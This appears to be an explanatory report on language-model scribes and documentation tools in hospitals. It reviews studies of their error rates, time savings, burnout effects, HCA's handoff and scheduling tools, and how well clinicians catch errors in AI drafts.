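People also leave things out and write things that nobody said. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Their own GPT-4 notes averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions per note, although the two studies may have used different definitions. They also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the GPT-4 notes but fewer omissions. All the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes a scribe, so they had an interest in a favourable comparison.

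Dictated notes also contain errors. Anderson and colleagues report that earlier studies found them in 4.8% to 71% of signed notes that clinicians had produced with dictation software. That range is as wide as the one for AI drafts, probably for some of the same reasons.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, compared notes from Suki, another commercial scribe, with physicians' notes. The study used recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties. For each visit, Suki and a specialist who had not been present each wrote a note from the recording and transcript. Two clinicians then rated both notes without knowing which was which.

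| Measure | Suki's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Hallucinations found | 31% | 20% |
| Preferred overall | 47% | 39% |

The raters found Suki's notes more thorough and better organised, but the physicians' notes more accurate, concise and consistent. They preferred Suki's notes slightly more often even though they found more hallucinations in them, which is a good reason not to use preference as a measure of safety.

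The same raters found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and in a fifth of the notes that specialists had written. Some of those in the specialists' notes may have been reasonable inferences that the raters couldn't find in the recording, so the 11-point difference is better evidence about the scribe than the 31% alone.

The Veterans study was less favourable to AI scribes, and human notes scored higher on all ten aspects. According to HealthDay (2026), the largest gap was in thoroughness, where the AI notes scored an average of 1.23 points lower out of 5. In the Suki study, thoroughness was one of the AI notes' strengths.

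The recordings may explain part of this. The Suki researchers excluded visits whose audio was too poor to transcribe, while the Veterans researchers deliberately included noise and masks. Suki also ran its study itself, and tested only one product. The Veterans figures average 11 products, so the best scribes may have come much closer to the clinicians than the averages suggest. Contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual suppliers.

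In both studies, the raters saw AI drafts that the treating clinician had not edited, although the edited note is what enters the patient's record. Anderson told Federal Practitioner, in the article on The Hospitalist's website, that there was no current research on the quality of edited notes.

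## Do AI-drafted notes save clinicians time?

AI-drafted notes usually save clinicians some time, but much less than some hospitals and suppliers report. In the controlled studies of clinics, they saved about 20 minutes a day or less. None of the controlled studies tested MedLM. HCA Healthcare reports savings of 60 to 90 minutes per 12-hour shift, but has not published a comparison with doctors working without the software. Clinicians report less burnout with AI scribes, even when the scribes save little or no time.

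### HCA's emergency departments

HCA began with a pilot in early 2023. About 75 emergency physicians at four hospitals used an Augmedix app, and software from Augmedix and Google turned their conversations with patients into draft notes. According to Google Cloud (2023), HCA was only exploring Med-PaLM 2 for later use. Augmedix added MedLM to its technology when Google launched it that December, HIT Consultant reported.

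In March 2024 an HCA executive called the results "generally pretty positive". Two months later, the head of Augmedix said HCA would extend the product to about 184 emergency departments, probably that autumn (Becker's Hospital Review, *HCA Healthcare readies for AI rollout in EDs*), but the expansion took much longer.

Commure, a healthcare software company, agreed to buy Augmedix for $139 million in July 2024. The two companies knew each other from working on related projects at HCA (Perna, 2024, *General Catalyst-backed Commure to buy Augmedix in $139M deal*). An HCA digital executive already sat on Commure's board, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Commure to acquire Augmedix in $139M digital health deal*. In October, HCA chose Commure as its partner to develop a new note-drafting platform, and the Augmedix team joined the work.

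It is unclear whether this platform uses any of Google's models. *HCA Healthcare, Commure to Deploy Ambient AI Platform Across Enterprise* (Pennic, 2024) mentions none. In *AI at Scale*, a KFF interview from May 2026, HCA's chief transformation officer, Michael Schlosser, said that HCA's nurse handoff tool uses Gemini, but he described the note-drafting platform without naming a model. The platform can't still be using MedLM, which Google withdrew in September 2025.

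Schlosser said the platform was live in 67 hospitals and would reach about 105 by the end of 2026. Doctors were using it for about 200,000 notes a month, including emergency notes, histories and physicals, and daily progress notes. He reported 81% of emergency clinicians had adopted it and that doctors saved an average of 60 to 90 minutes per 12-hour shift. The share of notes signed within 24 hours had risen from about 67% to almost 90%.

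These are HCA's own figures, and Schlosser disclosed that HCA has a small investment in Commure. He did not explain how HCA measured the time saved. The figure for signed notes is easier to trust, because record software normally logs when a doctor signs. But HCA was also moving its hospitals to a new record system, which may have contributed to the improvement in that figure.

Commure's chief executive claimed even larger savings in 2024, saying that the company's own scribe and Augmedix's saved physicians an average of two hours a day and cut documentation time by more than 80%, according to Miliard in *Augmedix acquired by Commure for $139M*.

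### The UCLA and Wisconsin trials

From November 2024 to January 2025, researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft DAX, or to write notes as usual. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the Nabla group's average writing time fell by 41 seconds per note, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. But the control group also became 18 seconds faster without a scribe, so only about 23 of the 41 seconds seem to be due to Nabla.

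After adjustment, Nabla reduced writing time by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX's estimated reduction of 1.7% was not significant. The interval in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* runs from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, so DAX may have saved some time. An earlier version of the paper, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, also compared the two products directly and found that writing time fell 7.8% more with Nabla than with DAX, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

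Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits and DAX in 33.5%. The average times seem to cover all of a physician's notes, including those written without the scribe. If Nabla saved time only on the notes it drafted, it saved about 80 seconds on each (23 ÷ 0.295). This is a rough estimate, because physicians may have chosen visits with simpler notes.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin tested Abridge with 66 clinicians over 24 weeks. In this stepped-wedge trial, clinicians were randomly assigned to start using the tool in week 1, 7 or 13, and those still waiting served as the control group. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day, with an interval of roughly 10 to 33 minutes.

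In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), work outside normal hours fell by half an hour a day, but this result depended on a few extreme values. When the researchers excluded the highest 3% of daily observations, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* says the scribe cut documentation time by 30 minutes a day. That seems to be the less reliable after-hours figure, since time spent on notes fell by 22 minutes.

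The Wisconsin trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the scribe and had completed training. They typically used it for 71% of notes, more than twice the rate at UCLA, which may be one reason they saved more time.

### A study of five health systems

A much larger study, published in *JAMA* in 2026, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,770 who did not. It followed them for more than two years at five US academic institutions. The researchers didn't assign the scribes at random, so they compared how much each group's working time changed. This removes differences between the groups that stayed constant, but not the effect of other changes adopters may have made to their habits.

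Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that clinicians who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation (a 10% reduction) and 13 fewer minutes in the electronic health record overall (3%). *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* specifies that the figures are per eight scheduled hours and gives an interval of 13.7 to 18.3 minutes for the reduction in documentation time. Time spent in the record outside working hours did not differ significantly between adopters and the comparison group.

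Adopters also saw 0.5 more patients a week, which brought in an extra $167 per clinician per month, or about $2,000 a year. This revenue alone covers the scribe only if the licence and support cost less than that. The lead author sat on an advisory board for Augmedix, but results this modest are little sign that she was promoting scribes.

A hospital can save more money if the software replaces human scribes. After the Wisconsin trial, the number of clinicians there who used remote scribes fell from 250 to 35, and Afshar and Baumann report that costs fell by $4.4 million.

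### Less burnout, even without much time saved

Burnout clearly improved in the Wisconsin trial. The average score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment improved only slightly.

At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% with either scribe compared with the control group. DAX did at least as well as Nabla, even though it had no detectable effect on writing time. On a scale from 0 to 4, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, although the uncertainty interval for Nabla narrowly includes zero.

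This suggests that much of the benefit comes from something other than spending less time writing. A doctor with a scribe has less to remember and can look at the patient instead of the screen. Ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they felt less mental strain and paid more attention to patients. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the *JAMA* study, also thinks the time saved probably doesn't fully explain the lower burnout seen in earlier research.

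A trial at Duke fits this explanation. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two products in turn. Burnout related to work and personal life fell with both, but clinicians did about as much work outside scheduled hours as before.

The size of the effect is still uncertain. Clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who had looked forward to getting one may have rated their work more favourably. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days at six health systems, but the study had no control group. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pooled such studies, gives prediction intervals for burnout (the range in which a new study's result would probably fall) that include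 the possibility of no effect, so a hospital can't count on an improvement.

### Why is HCA's figure so much larger?

The closest comparison is with other emergency departments, because emergency doctors work differently from doctors in clinics. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10,344 patient encounters at Stanford. When physicians used DAX, they spent 73 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift. Using it for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. They used it for 18% of patients, which works out at about four minutes per shift.

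In a study of more than 198,000 encounters at four emergency departments, AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes saved 3.3 minutes (Dutta, 2026, *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden*).

The table converts the main results to a 12-hour shift with 30 patients, which is the same pace as 20 patients in eight hours. The conversions are rough, especially for clinics.

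| Source | Setting | How often clinicians used the scribe | Time saved per 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health (Nabla) | Clinics | 29.5% of visits | 12 minutes |
| Mass General Brigham | Five academic institutions | Varied | 24 minutes |
| Afshar and Baumann | Clinics | 71% of notes | 32 minutes |
| Preiksaitis and colleagues | Emergency department | Every patient (assumed) | 36 minutes |
| Dutta | Emergency departments | Every patient (assumed) | 48 minutes |
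| KFF (HCA) | Emergency departments and hospital wards | Not stated | 60 to 90 minutes |

HCA's doctors probably use their scribe for more patients than most doctors in the studies did. In the *JAMA* study, 32% of adopters used a scribe for more than half of their visits, and those who did had three times the reduction in documentation time. But HCA's 81% seems to be the share of emergency clinicians who use the platform, which could be much higher than the share of patients they use it for. More frequent use can't explain the whole gap either, because the emergency figures in the table already assume that doctors use the scribe for every patient.

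HCA's platform also drafts histories and physicals, where it may save more time because these notes are long. But Dutta reports smaller effects in community hospitals than in academic centres, and HCA has many community hospitals.

If HCA's figure comes from asking doctors, it could be far from what computer logs would show. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared physicians' reports with logged time at the University of California, San Francisco. Of 252 physicians surveyed, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their answers were not significantly associated with the change in their logged time. The researchers estimated that a physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant reduction.

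Stanford's logs stop counting after five seconds without activity, so they may miss the time a doctor spends trying to remember what a patient said. A scribe could save some of that time, and the logs wouldn't show it.

HCA's average may also leave out the doctors who benefit least, because doctors who find that a scribe saves them no time will probably stop using it, and an average of current users would then exclude them. Randomised trials normally still count people who rarely use the scribe in their group's result. But the UCLA and Wisconsin trials also relied on volunteers, so their results may be better than a hospital would get from its whole staff.

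Part of the difference may be real. HCA's doctors spent more than two years refining the platform with Commure, whose chief executive told Schlosser that it had reached about version 300. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials ended in early 2025, and notes from newer products may need less editing.

To save 60 to 90 minutes over 30 patients, HCA's doctors would have to save two to three minutes on each. That is about half to 70% of the 4 minutes 14 seconds per patient that Stanford's physicians spent on average on documentation during the shift when they had no AI scribe. The share would be smaller if HCA's notes took longer to begin with. An emergency department that expects to use a scribe for nearly every patient would be safer planning to save 30 to 50 minutes per shift.

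### Does the saving leave enough time to check the draft?

A large time saving isn't always a good sign, because a doctor can save time by checking the draft less carefully. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a study of simulated primary care visits, found that AI scribes cut documentation time by 69%. But the whole encounter was not significantly shorter once the time spent reviewing and editing the drafts was included. A supplier's claim of an 80% reduction may also leave out some of the checking time.

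The Stanford figures suggest that many doctors don't read the whole note. Notes written with the scribe averaged 9,442 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, which would take about six minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Physicians averaged less than three minutes per patient on documentation during the shift. Some of the text was probably familiar template wording that they could safely skim, and the logs may have missed some silent reading, but there was still little time for a careful check.

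One extra minute of checking per patient would reduce the time saved at Stanford from 73 seconds to 13. The extra check could easily be worthwhile, because if about one draft in 20 contains a potentially serious error, as at UC Davis, a doctor who sees 30 patients in a shift will have one or two such drafts. At UCLA, the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns, and physicians reported one mild patient safety event.

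Doctors may also put off checking the drafts. At Stanford, time spent on documentation after the shift rose by nine seconds per patient, and Preiksaitis and colleagues suggest that some doctors were finishing their edits then. By then, they may have forgotten details that the draft omitted.

Human scribes seem to leave doctors with less to do than AI drafts do. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, describe a study of 710 emergency encounters in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients with the AI tool Abridge and 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. The notes were of similar quality, so the extra time with Abridge may have been needed to bring its drafts up to the same standard.

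A hospital could also use up the saved time by scheduling more patients. This has happened very little so far. The *JAMA* study found only one extra visit every two weeks, and Dutta reports no increase in patients seen per hour. The San Francisco researchers warn that asking clinicians to see more patients could cancel out the improvement in well-being. It would also leave them less time to check each draft.

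HCA has added checks that don't depend on the treating doctor. According to Schlosser, a second language model looks for hallucinations in the drafts, and staff regularly review a sample of notes by hand. These checks could catch some errors without taking up doctors' time, but he gave no figures for how many they find.

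## How well do the models handle handoffs, messages and other routine tasks?

Language models write handoff reports and other routine documents that clinicians mostly find useful, but in direct comparisons the models' drafts contained more errors than physicians' drafts. HCA's Nurse Handoff is one of the few hospital tools known to have run on MedLM. HCA says safety reports about handoffs fell by about 80% with the tool, but it doesn't seem to have published how it measured this. Mistakes in scheduling, billing or insurance paperwork can also affect patients, usually by delaying their care.

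### HCA's Nurse Handoff

Nurses at HCA's hospitals change shifts every 12 hours. The outgoing nurse tells the incoming one about each patient's condition, recent results, medicines and outstanding tasks, as well as things that may not be in the record, such as how the patient slept. To prepare, nurses traditionally search the record, make handwritten notes and rely on memory. HCA's nurses do about 60,000 of these handoffs a day, so even a low error rate would lead to many mistakes.

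Software for this job is older than large language models. *Making effective use of healthcare data using data-to-text technology* (2018) describes BT-Nurse, a program for neonatal intensive care that summarised 12 hours of patient data. In a two-month trial on a ward, most of its summaries were understandable, accurate and helpful.

HCA was testing its own handoff tool by August 2023. According to Google Cloud, the prompts directed the model to focus on medication changes, lab results, changes in vital signs, the patient's concerns and the response to treatment. In March 2024, Healthcare Brew's *HCA Healthcare pilots Google AI to aid handoff documentation* reported that dozens of nurses on general wards at two hospitals were trying a version built on MedLM. The model wrote a summary and a task list, which the outgoing nurse could edit before handing over.

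Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?* describes the later design. The nurse sees the health record on one side of the screen and the model's summary on the other. The software uses retrieval-augmented generation to find citations for what the model writes. MedLM had no such feature, so the developers had to build it into the surrounding software. Nurses can also add notes during the shift, which gives the tool information that was never in the record.

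*Empowering Care Teams With the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Schlosser, 2025) shows a nurse's spoken handoff next to the tool's summary for a 29-year-old woman with very high blood pressure. The nurse says the patient has anaemia and "something else, I can't remember", and only later recalls the kidney injury. She also says emergency staff gave more blood pressure drugs than she had ever seen. The summary lists two of those drugs and the patient's lupus medicines.

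The two accounts don't fully agree, however. The nurse describes an acute kidney injury, which may be reversible. According to the summary, the patient now has stage 4 chronic kidney disease, which is usually irreversible. Both could be true, but the incoming nurse would have to ask.

HCA's nurses helped correct the tool by holding mock handoffs with real, de-identified records and listing everything wrong with the model's version. Engineers then changed the system, and the team repeated the process dozens of times, Schlosser told KFF. Samantha Hall, a nurse in Tennessee who took part in three or four rounds, told Google that the drafts became more accurate each time and had less "fluff". Trials at eight hospitals then produced about 7,000 comments, including requests to organise the information differently. By May 2026 the tool was in a pilot at 12 hospitals.

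Few other hospitals could repeat this process. Schlosser himself said that most health systems would struggle to make such investments.

The model behind HCA's tool also changed. In July 2025, *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that the tool used MedLM, which Google withdrew two months later. By May 2026 the tool ran on Gemini. HCA doesn't seem to have said when it switched, so its 2025 results could come from either model.

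### What do HCA's results show?

HCA and Google have released several sets of results. The most striking comes from an internal 2025 study, which HCA Healthcare's *Industry-Leading Innovation Produces Industry-Leading Outcomes* (2026) describes in one sentence.

| Date | Hospitals | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | One | Nurses rated the tool 86% factual and 90% helpful | Google |
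| 2025 | Pilot sites | 92% of nurses surveyed found the summaries factual and 94% found them helpful | Schlosser |
| 2025 | Not stated | 83% fewer safety events related to handoffs, and a 95% quality rating | HCA Healthcare |
| May 2026 | 12 in the pilot | About 80% fewer safety reports related to handoffs | KFF |

The 92% in Schlosser's slides is the share of nurses who found the summaries factual, not the share of statements that were true. It could therefore include nurses who overlooked an error. The 86% may also be a share of nurses.

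The 95% rating covers factuality, coverage, coherence, conciseness and helpfulness. Schlosser's slides show results between 92% and 96% on the same five measures, averaging about 94%, so the 95% is probably also based on nurses' opinions.

The fall in safety events would matter much more than the ratings. But HCA doesn't seem to have published the study's method, the number of events or a comparison with hospitals that didn't use the tool. The 80% figure is for events that staff reported, and Schlosser said many were near misses, meaning mistakes that could have harmed a patient but didn't.

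The number of reports depends on three things:

Reports = handoffs × share with a safety problem × share of those problems that staff report

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 handoffs in a month, 1% of them have a safety problem, and staff report one problem in ten. That makes ten reports. If the tool cuts the problem rate to 0.2%, reports fall by 80%, to two. But they also fall to two if the problem rate stays at 1% and staff report only one problem in 50.

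Staff could file fewer safety reports for reasons unrelated to safety. Nurse Handoff has a button for flagging hallucinations, errors and omissions, and some nurses may press it instead of filing a report. Nurses may also never notice an omission. If the summary leaves out an allergy and neither nurse remembers it, nobody will report it unless the patient has a reaction.

At the same time, HCA was moving its hospitals to a new record system, which could have improved handoffs by itself. It had also begun to use AI to identify near misses, according to *HCA's AI-backed safety strategy* in Becker's Hospital Review. Better detection would normally increase the count, so it is unlikely to explain a fall, but it makes different years harder to compare.

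Sample size also matters. An 83% reduction could well be due to chance if events fell from six to one, but not if they fell from 600 to 100.

Some real improvement is plausible because a nurse with a good summary has less to remember, but the figures can't show how large the improvement is or how many patients avoided harm.

### Handoff drafts in published studies

The closest published study to HCA's project also used a Google model. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) connected Gemini 1.5 Pro to the nursing software of three hospitals in Taiwan. For each patient, the software collects data such as laboratory results from the past 48 hours. It sends each type of data to the model with a separate prompt and assembles the answers into a draft, which the nurse corrects and confirms.

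The average time per handover fell from about 3.9 minutes in September 2024 to about 1.9 minutes in October, when the hospitals introduced the model. The study's statistical analysis found a smaller saving of 63 seconds (95% confidence interval 54 to 73). The three hospitals complete more than 100,000 handovers a month, so even the smaller saving would total about 1,900 hours a month. The model cost about two cents per handover. The study had only one month of earlier data and no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

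Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues didn't record why, so an edit could be anything from a corrected dose to a stylistic change. They also didn't measure the drafts' accuracy.

The team found one problem serious enough to change the design. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the record. The team instructed it to use only the data provided and required nurses to check every draft, but still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. The software now displays vital signs without passing them through the model. This is sensible because copying a number doesn't require a language model, and a false temperature looks just like a real one.

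The model still writes recommendations for nursing care, which are inferences, even though it is instructed to avoid them. A nurse can at least judge from experience whether a recommendation makes sense.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did measure accuracy, but for handoffs from the emergency department to the ward. The system tested used fixed rules to copy test results, vital signs and medicines. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, wrote the narrative. Three emergency physicians rated the system's notes and physicians' notes for the same 50 patients.

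| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety (out of 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Rate of incorrectness | 9.6% | 2.0% |

None of the notes seemed likely to cause a life-threatening error. But in 8.7% of ratings, the physicians thought missing information in the model's note created a risk at the next most serious level, and in 7.3% they thought faulty logic did. Neither problem reached that level in the physicians' notes. Hallucinations were rare and at worst posed a mild risk.

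The model's handoff notes got higher automated scores than the physicians' notes, although physicians considered the model's notes less safe. On ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs that a summary shares with a reference text, the model scored 0.322 and the physicians 0.088. The reference texts were corrected handoff notes like those used to train the model, which may be why its wording was closer to them.

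Llama 2 is now very old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but newer work still raises concerns. Hagland (2026), in *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test*, reports on a review of 117 summaries written after children's operations. The nurses found that AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. Timeliness is a particular problem for handoffs because a summary can't include changes made to the plan after it was written. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) also cites a study in which emergency staff found omissions and mischaracterisations in AI handoff summaries.

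Many nurses have had similar experiences with automated tools in general. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 2,300 of its members in 2024, and 48% said that automated reports often didn't match their own assessments, according to Healthcare Brew. The survey was not about Nurse Handoff, and nurses who distrust such tools may have been more likely to answer.

### An after-visit summary, field by field

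A model's instructions determine what it does when information is missing. Google Cloud published a sample MedLM prompt for turning a doctor's note into an after-visit summary for the patient. The summary has 12 fields, with headings such as "My next steps are". The prompt requires a sixth-grade reading level, suitable for a child of 11 or 12, and no jargon.

For six of the fields, the prompt specifies what to write if the note doesn't contain the information. It uses "Not available" for the patient's or doctor's name, and "Not specified", "No new diagnosis" or "no changes" for other fields.

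Here is a short invented note:

Maria Lopez, 61-year-old woman. Dizzy on standing for one week. Blood pressure 98/60. Stop amlodipine. Recheck in two weeks.

Three of the fields would work like this:

| Field | What to write if the note doesn't say | Correct answer for this note |
|---|---|---|
| Today I was seen by | "Not available" | Not available |
| Changes to my medications are | "no changes" | Stop taking amlodipine, your blood pressure medicine. |
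| I should seek immediate medical attention if | "Not specified" | Not specified |

In the first field, the instruction discourages the model from inventing a doctor's name. Maria knows which doctor she saw, so a missing name does no harm.

The last field is also correct, but less helpful. The doctor may have told Maria to call an ambulance if she fainted, but not written it down. The summary then gives her no warning signs, even though the model followed the prompt exactly.

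The medication field carries the greatest risk. Suppose the doctor told Maria to stop amlodipine but forgot to put it in the note. The model is then supposed to write "no changes", and she might keep taking a drug that is making her dizzy. That statement would be false, whereas "Not available" would show that information is missing. "No new diagnosis" could be false for the same reason. A hospital could reduce this risk by changing the wording to "The note does not mention any changes".

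A model may also fail to follow the prompt. As with MedLM's other summaries, hospitals had to test for themselves how often that happened.

### Draft replies to patients

Patients send their doctors questions through hospital websites and apps, and some record systems now draft the replies. Drafting a reply is harder than summarising a note because the answer often isn't in the record and the model has to give advice.

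*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) tested GPT-4 on drafting replies to 100 simulated questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists reviewed the drafts and considered 58% fit to send without editing. In about 7% of their assessments, they thought sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm, and in one case death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

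For example, a man having chemotherapy might write that he has a temperature of 38.5°C and ask how much paracetamol he can take. Chemotherapy can leave patients unable to fight an infection, so a draft reply that gives the correct dose but leaves out that he needs to go to hospital could be fatal, even if every statement in it is true.

GPT-4's drafts were also longer than the doctors' own replies, with a median of 169 words compared with 34. The extra text may contain useful advice, but the doctor has to check all of it, and a patient may miss the most important point.

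Current models are probably better at recognising emergencies. But in the 2025 HealthBench results, models were still weak at asking for missing information, and a patient's message may leave out something important. A hospital could have staff sort messages by urgency before a model drafts anything, so that a reassuring draft doesn't affect how urgent they judge a message to be.

### Discharge and chart summaries

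A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital and what still needs to be done. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared the two kinds of summary for 100 stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers scored the model's and the physicians' narratives similarly for overall quality. The model's were more concise but less complete, and averaged more errors (2.9 per summary, compared with 1.8 in the physicians').

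All the stays lasted three to six days. Longer stays produce more notes, so a model has more chances to leave out something important, such as a biopsy result still pending when the patient went home. The patient's own doctor might then not know to look for it.

In earlier work that Hartman and colleagues cite, 62% of an older model's summaries of hospital stays met the standard of care for a discharge summary. That rate is too low to use the summaries without careful editing. HCA told KFF in May 2026 that it was about to introduce automated discharge summaries widely.

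Chart summaries do a similar job at any point in a patient's care. Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, introduced a Gemini-based tool called Ekam in June 2025. Perry (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian nurse 'on tour' to roll out Ekam AI tool*, reports that a clinician presses a button in the patient's chart and Ekam summarises the notes in about 45 seconds. Margia Fonseca, a cancer nurse, helped design the template for her specialty by listing what she most wants to know about a patient, such as past chemotherapy and drug reactions.

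A fixed list of questions should reduce omissions because the model has to look for each item, but it won't help with important facts that the questions don't cover. Fonseca also pointed out that the tool depends on doctors and nurse practitioners filing their notes on time.

By October 2025, about 1,200 clinicians had generated more than 17,000 summaries, an average of 14 each in about four months, or less than one a week. *Hackensack Meridian to deploy Google-powered AI agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says that more than 7,000 clinicians had access, so most had not used the tool. The rollout was still early, and Fonseca was visiting hospitals to demonstrate the tool.

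Hackensack collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, but neither article gives accuracy figures. The best indication comes from the MLCR-AA test of long medical records, in which current models rarely contradicted the record but often gave incomplete answers. Fonseca suggested that if a patient calls and says she doesn't want to live, a social worker who has never met her could get a summary of her psychiatric history within a minute. That could be valuable, but a summary that left out an earlier suicide attempt could be falsely reassuring.

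### Scheduling, coding and insurance approval

Some administrative tools, such as HCA's scheduling software Timpani, don't use language models. Timpani predicts how busy each unit will be and assigns nurses accordingly. Schlosser reports that its forecasts for six emergency departments in early 2025 were off by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 arrivals per hour.

Schlosser called Timpani a "cautionary tale" in his interview with KFF. Its forecasts were reasonable, but head nurses had personal arrangements with their staff that the software didn't account for, so they edited its schedules and lost some of the time it was supposed to save. Schlosser said HCA had rolled it out to 130 hospitals, while Justice, in *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, puts the number using it at nearly 80. The figures may date from different times.

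Nurses at several HCA sites have complained that Timpani ignores their shift preferences, and have raised concerns about staffing (Twenter, 2026, *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool*). *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override such a system. A bad schedule affects patients when it leaves a shift with too few nurses or with nobody who has the right skills.

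Coding means translating a clinical note into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, which insurers use to decide what to pay. If a draft note records a suspected heart attack as confirmed, the code will probably repeat the mistake. The bill may then be wrong, and the diagnosis can stay in the patient's record, where another doctor may later rely on it.

Errors in insurance approvals are more likely to affect care directly. Schlosser, a neurosurgeon by training, recalled having to phone an insurer to explain why a patient needed six more weeks of physical therapy. If a model drafted that request from the record but left out that the patient still couldn't climb stairs, the insurer might refuse, and the therapy would stop until someone appealed. Even an accurate note can delay approval if the doctor signs it late, because insurers often wait for the notes before deciding.

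The harm from a delay depends on the treatment. A two-week delay may matter little for a routine knee scan but a lot for chemotherapy. These errors can also be harder to notice than a mistake in a handoff. A nurse at the bedside may see that the patient doesn't match the summary, but a doctor may not learn that an approval has failed until the patient misses the treatment.

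## Do clinicians catch the errors when they review a draft?

Clinicians catch some errors in AI drafts but miss many. In the most direct experiment, primary care physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the message drafts that contained a planted error. Nobody seems to have published a count of the errors that remain in AI-drafted notes after a clinician signs them, so it is unclear how well review works in everyday practice.

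Hospitals that use these tools assume that the person who approves a draft will catch its errors. Google made the same assumption when it allowed MedLM only for drafts that a professional would review. The error rates from UC Davis and elsewhere are for drafts before review, so the risk to patients depends heavily on how many of those errors reviewers miss.

### Why errors are easy to miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. It was a problem in hospitals long before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the false diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs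 and blood thinners.

Language models may make the problem worse because they write fluently. A sentence with the wrong dose reads as well as one with the right dose, so the style doesn't help the reader notice the error. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

People also stop checking a tool that is usually right. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital group Providence, gave an example in The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). A doctor types "ASA 325 mg qd", and the software turns it into an instruction for the patient to take an aspirin every day. After enough correct translations, Shah said, "you stop reading the patient part". If the software then misreads ASA as an anaesthesia assessment, the doctor won't notice.

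Checking also takes time, which gives busy doctors a strong incentive to skim. Stanford's emergency physicians spent less than half as long on documentation as it would take to read a typical AI-drafted note in full. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to verify. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would need to write their own (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

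Omissions are a particular problem in notes, because the doctor has to remember what is missing. An AI scribe may weaken that memory, since writing a note may help a doctor remember the visit, as Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) point out in *AI Scribes in Health Care*. They cite an experiment outside medicine in which people who wrote with a language model recalled less of their work. Nobody has shown the same effect in doctors, and a doctor who isn't taking notes may pay more attention to the patient and remember more.

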